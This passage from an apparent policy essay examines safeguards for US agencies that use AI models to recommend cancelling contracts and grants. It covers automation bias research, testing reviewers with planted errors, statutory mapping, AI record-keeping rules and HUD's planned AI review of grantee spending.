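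The statute that requires a program still binds the agency whatever tools it uses, and American courts can require the agency to explain its methods. Ascher and Lewis note that an agency that relies on a mathematical model to write a rule must explain the model's assumptions and defend them if challenged. They reason that an agency that uses a language model must also explain how it chose and prompted the model and why it trusts the results. This requirement would be a safeguard, but it usually takes effect only after someone has sued.

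### Experiments on human review

Most of these rules rely on a person to check the AI's recommendations. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even with Humans in the Loop*, calls this the default approach in American policy, from the White House's national framework to new state laws.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an early experiment on automation bias in which students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to point out an event, these students responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had no aid. Students with the aid also followed its wrong advice when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

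When a model overlooks a statute, the reviewer is in much the same position as the students whose aid missed an event. Nothing on the screen looks wrong, so the reviewer has no particular reason to search for a missing statute.

Research on government decisions has had more mixed results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. They found no evidence that people followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice from either source if it matched a stereotype. The civil servants did not show this tendency, perhaps because the recent childcare benefits scandal had made them more careful. These findings do not contradict the flight experiment, which compared having an aid with having none. Together, the two studies suggest that people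 become less careful when they get confident advice from any source, so an agency that replaced ChatGPT with a consultant might have the same problem.

The reviewer's expertise also matters. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when the people alone were better at the task than the AI alone. A lawyer who knows the program may therefore add much more as a reviewer than a generalist would.

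Some critics argue that requiring human review can do harm. If reviewers can't do the checking that a rule requires, the rule still makes a bad tool look respectable, and the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewers when something goes wrong. Before an agency uses an algorithm, these critics would make it justify using one at all and show that people can oversee it.

The VA's experience partly supports this criticism. The department and Lavingia both defended the script by pointing to human review, but neither said how many of its mistakes the reviewers had caught. Still, the VA terminated far fewer contracts than the script flagged, so it would probably have done worse without them.

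### When review works

Reviewers need enough time to look up facts that the model did not have, enough knowledge of the program to recognize a mistake, and the power to reject the recommendation. McDonald knew the humanities projects and objected in writing, but treated the decision as DOGE's to make. Some VA employees knew their contracts well but had only hours to defend them. In Michigan, staff often relied on the same averaged wages that the computer used.

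An agency can test whether its reviewers catch mistakes. Airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice. An agency could add 50 programs that lawyers know to be mandatory to the AI's list of programs to end, label them "not required", and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 30, they are probably missing about 40 percent of the real errors, and nobody should sign the list yet. The agency would have to track the planted programs and remove them before anyone acted on them.

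### Checks on the law and on missing information

Under one proposal, lawyers would map the governing statutes before anyone runs a model. For each program, they would record the law that created it, the appropriation that pays for it, any duties either one imposes, and who has the power to end the program. For grants, this is less work than it sounds because the government's public catalog of assistance programs already names the law behind each program, and one entry can cover thousands of grants.

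Contracts have no such catalog. If a lawyer spent half an hour on each of the VA's 90,000 contracts, the work would take:

90,000 × 0.5 hours = 45,000 hours

This would occupy about 22 lawyers for a year. The VA could afford that, but could not finish in the 30 days the executive order allowed. Checking only the 2,000 contracts the script flagged would take 1,000 hours, or one week for 25 lawyers. But by then officials would already have seen a savings total and might resist reducing it, as Australian officials did with Robodebt.

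A second proposal would require a model to cite the law whenever it labels a program "not required". This is difficult because Congress rarely declares that a program is optional. But the model could quote the provision that gives the agency a choice, which often uses the word "may", and list the statutes it had searched. A reviewer could then quickly catch an invented or misread provision. The reviewer would still miss a duty in a law that nobody had searched, and might trust the label too much because a quotation looks like proof.

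Keeping a program when information is missing would have prevented the ceiling-lift contract from being marked, but it costs money when the program turns out to be useless. It also rewards managers for keeping incomplete files, which would protect their programs from cuts. A deadline would help. The program could stay for 60 days, for example, while a named employee found the missing facts, and a manager who did not supply them would have to explain why.

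### The deciding official and the records

Whoever approves a cut should have the legal power to make it. DOGE's staff did not have that power over the humanities grants. OMB's memorandum requires a signature only from the person who accepts the risk of using the tool, and that person does not have to be the one responsible for each cut.

Naming an official requires little except time, but an official with 1,400 letters to sign may well sign them without reading them. Asking the official to write a short explanation for each program, and another wherever the staff disagree with the model, would keep the work manageable and make it harder to approve a list without thinking.

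The official's explanation will be more useful if the agency keeps the prompts and outputs behind it. The government's first version of the record in the humanities case omitted all of them. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), using AI does not in itself create a federal record. A prompt probably becomes one if an employee saves it in an agency system and shares it or uses it for official purposes, and an output probably does if the agency saves it and uses it for official business. Fox's prompt and the answers he copied into his spreadsheet seem to qualify.

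The guidance has two gaps that matter for cancellations. According to the National Archives, results an agency does not act on are probably not records. ChatGPT's "no" for the West Texas veterans' project might therefore not be a record, although McMahon used it as evidence that DOGE had discriminated. An agency may also destroy an "intermediary" record once staff have used it to create a later one. An official could argue that a model's raw answers were just a step toward the final list.

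These exceptions are understandable, since the government's AI deals had more than 3.4 million users by May 2026, according to *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026). But for a cancellation list, the agency should keep every prompt and answer, including those for programs it did not cancel, and note which version of the model it used. Storing these records would cost almost nothing. But because they can cause officials to lose a lawsuit, some officials may be tempted to use private accounts or disappearing messages.

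### Notice, staged cuts and audits

According to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, Idaho used an automated system to cut some people's benefit budgets by up to 35 percent without disclosing the system or explaining the cuts. The state then withheld the formula as a trade secret until a court forced its release.

When a program ends, the people who would have used it next year may never know they lost anything. An agency would therefore need to publish each proposed cut, with the law it relied on and the part AI played, and wait perhaps 30 days for comments before acting. This delays the savings and favors organized recipients, who will write in far greater numbers than taxpayers who would each gain a few cents. Officials should read the comments for facts, such as an overlooked statute, and not count them as votes.

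American budget law complicates staged, reversible cuts, even though they seem like the safest option. An agency that stops making awards for three months to see what happens has delayed spending, which may be an illegal deferral without a permitted reason and a message to Congress. If the pause lasts until the appropriation expires, the cut becomes permanent.

A better approach would be to cut a few optional items at a time, starting with the ones that are easiest to restore, and keep money available to restore them. An agency can buy a software license again within days, but it may never get back a research team whose members have found other jobs. Cutting gradually doesn't make it lawful to end a mandatory program.

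Auditors could later take random samples of the cancelled items and the items the model left alone, and check each item against the law and what happened afterward. This would come too late for most of the cancelled items but could improve the next list. But agencies would have to get better at learning from experience. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that four agencies, including the VA, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. All four agreed to start collecting them.

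LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes a much stronger check, under which agencies could not use AI for certain sensitive purposes until Congress had approved the specific system by law. Involving Congress makes some sense when its own programs are at stake. But Congress would be approving a tool without knowing which programs the tool would recommend ending, and if it had time to pass a law, it could instead repeal the programs it no longer wanted.

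### How much to leave to a model

Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, would limit language models to work that accountable officials can meaningfully review and validate. He thinks agencies could use the models to review research, set out competing views or find weaknesses in a draft. He suggests that a model may not be suitable for a task if officials have no practical way to tell whether its answers are accurate.

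That is a good rule for 2026, and the DOGE tools would not have met it, but it may be too strict in the long run. Officials can't fully check a specialist lawyer's advice either, and they trust it largely because of the lawyer's training and record. If a model had been tested on hundreds of programs and missed fewer legal duties than lawyers did, it might deserve similar trust. The STARA search system has already found provisions that government attorneys had missed.

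Cary Coglianese, the law professor who criticized the VA's plan to bring work in-house, wrote *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (The Regulatory Review, 2022) with Alicia Lai. They point out that people get tired, forget things, favor evidence for what they already believe and go along with the group, and they cite one researcher's estimate that about half of all organizational decisions fail. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022), they conclude that an agency should ask whether a computer would work better than its existing process, not whether the computer is perfect.

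This is the right comparison, but their conditions are demanding. The agency must state its goal precisely enough to measure success, have relevant and current data, and show that the system improves on what it replaces. "Find every law that requires this agency to report to Congress" is precise enough, but "Find waste" is not, because people disagree about what a program is worth. Data & Society's *Dispelling Myths of AI and Efficiency* (2025) lists as a myth the idea that AI objectively decides which programs to cut. Coglianese's argument therefore supports using models to map the law much more than using them to choose what to end. According to Government Executive, he believes that the government underuses AI but has warned about the quality of some language models.

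Others worry that too many checks will protect waste. In *Can AI help us to humanize government?*, Howard (2026) says he found that disciplining a student in New York City could involve 66 legal steps and considerations. He thinks such procedures prevent officials from using their judgment, and he wants AI to help reformers design simpler rules. He criticizes DOGE's use of AI as "scattershot". But someone who shares his concern about procedures could fairly object that with all the checks above, nobody would bother to end a useless program.

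Restricting AI recommendations could mean losing savings. Senator Jon Husted estimates that a tool that helps experts trim Ohio's state code will save $44 million and 58,000 hours of work over a decade, according to Government Executive. He was promoting a bill to give the federal government a similar tool, so the figures may be too high.

The best response is to match the checks to the stakes. For a $20,000 subscription, a named official and a saved prompt would probably be enough, while a proposal to close a program would justify all the checks. Skipping the legal check saves very little, because an agency that unlawfully ends a mandatory program may have to spend years in court and then restore it. Some free-market advocates also support oversight. *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes* (Sill, 2026), a commentary for the free-market Reason Foundation, calls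 for clear rules, human oversight and enforceable accountability.

### HUD's review of grant spending

HUD, where DOGE tried out its regulation tool, has been preparing to use AI to review grant spending. Irving Dennis, the department's acting chief financial officer, told senators in July 2026 that HUD does not know how its grantees spend the roughly $77 billion it sends them each year. According to FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (2026), he wants to use AI to obtain the invoice or contract behind every check a grantee writes to a vendor. He called a pilot with 10 grantees a "great success" and was aiming for a September 30 launch.

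As HUD describes it, the tool looks for waste, fraud and abuse and does not recommend ending programs. That purpose is more modest than DOGE's, and it is legitimate, since Congress presumably wants grantees to spend the money properly. But officials looking for cuts could easily turn to a list of flagged grantees. Housing and technology experts told FedScoop that they feared political misuse of the tool and worried that small grantees might not be able to afford to contest its errors.

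OMB presumes that detecting the fraudulent use of government services is a high-impact use, so HUD would probably need a written reason to treat the tool as anything else. The pilot may have been exempt from testing and an impact assessment, but a system for all grantees would not be. As of late September, the tool did not appear in HUD's AI inventory, although a source at the agency said HUD was updating the inventory. None of the dozens of housing organizations and think tanks that FedScoop contacted had known about the tool.

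A pilot with 10 grantees can't reveal much about errors. Suppose that the tool would wrongly flag 5 percent of honest grantees. The chance that it would flag none of 10 honest ones is:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

So even if the tool later wrongly flagged one honest grantee in 20, the pilot would more likely than not have gone smoothly.

Checking every payment can also flag many proper ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that grantees make a million payments a year, of which 5,000 are improper, and that the tool catches 90 percent of the improper payments but also flags 2 percent of the proper ones.

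5,000 × 0.90 = 4,500 correct flags

995,000 × 0.02 = 19,900 false flags

More than four in five flags would be wrong. That would be tolerable if a flag led to a phone call, but not if it froze a homeless shelter's money. HUD should therefore decide what a flag can lead to before it tries to make the tool more accurate. A missing invoice should lead to a request for the invoice, not a finding of fraud like those MiDAS made against people who had not returned a form.

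HUD could also begin by running the tool on payments that its staff have already audited, with no consequences for the grantees, to measure the tool's error rate. HUD should save the results for payments that the tool did not flag, so that auditors can check whether it treats similar grantees alike.

HUD's lawyers would need to determine what each program's law allows the agency to do after AI flags a problem. Under the Community Development Block Grant program, for example, HUD must divide most of the money among cities and states by formula. It can reduce or stop a city's payments if the city has substantially failed to comply with the law, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A suspicious invoice could be a reason to start that process, but it could not replace the hearing. HUD would still have no power to close the program, however many cities were flagged.

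Since January 2026 HUD has been changing its funding notices and grant agreements to prepare for the tool. HUD could use them to tell grantees what triggers a flag, which official will review it and how long they have to respond. HUD has also brought in an outside provider to train grantees and help them with technical problems, which could also help small organizations answer flags they think are wrong.
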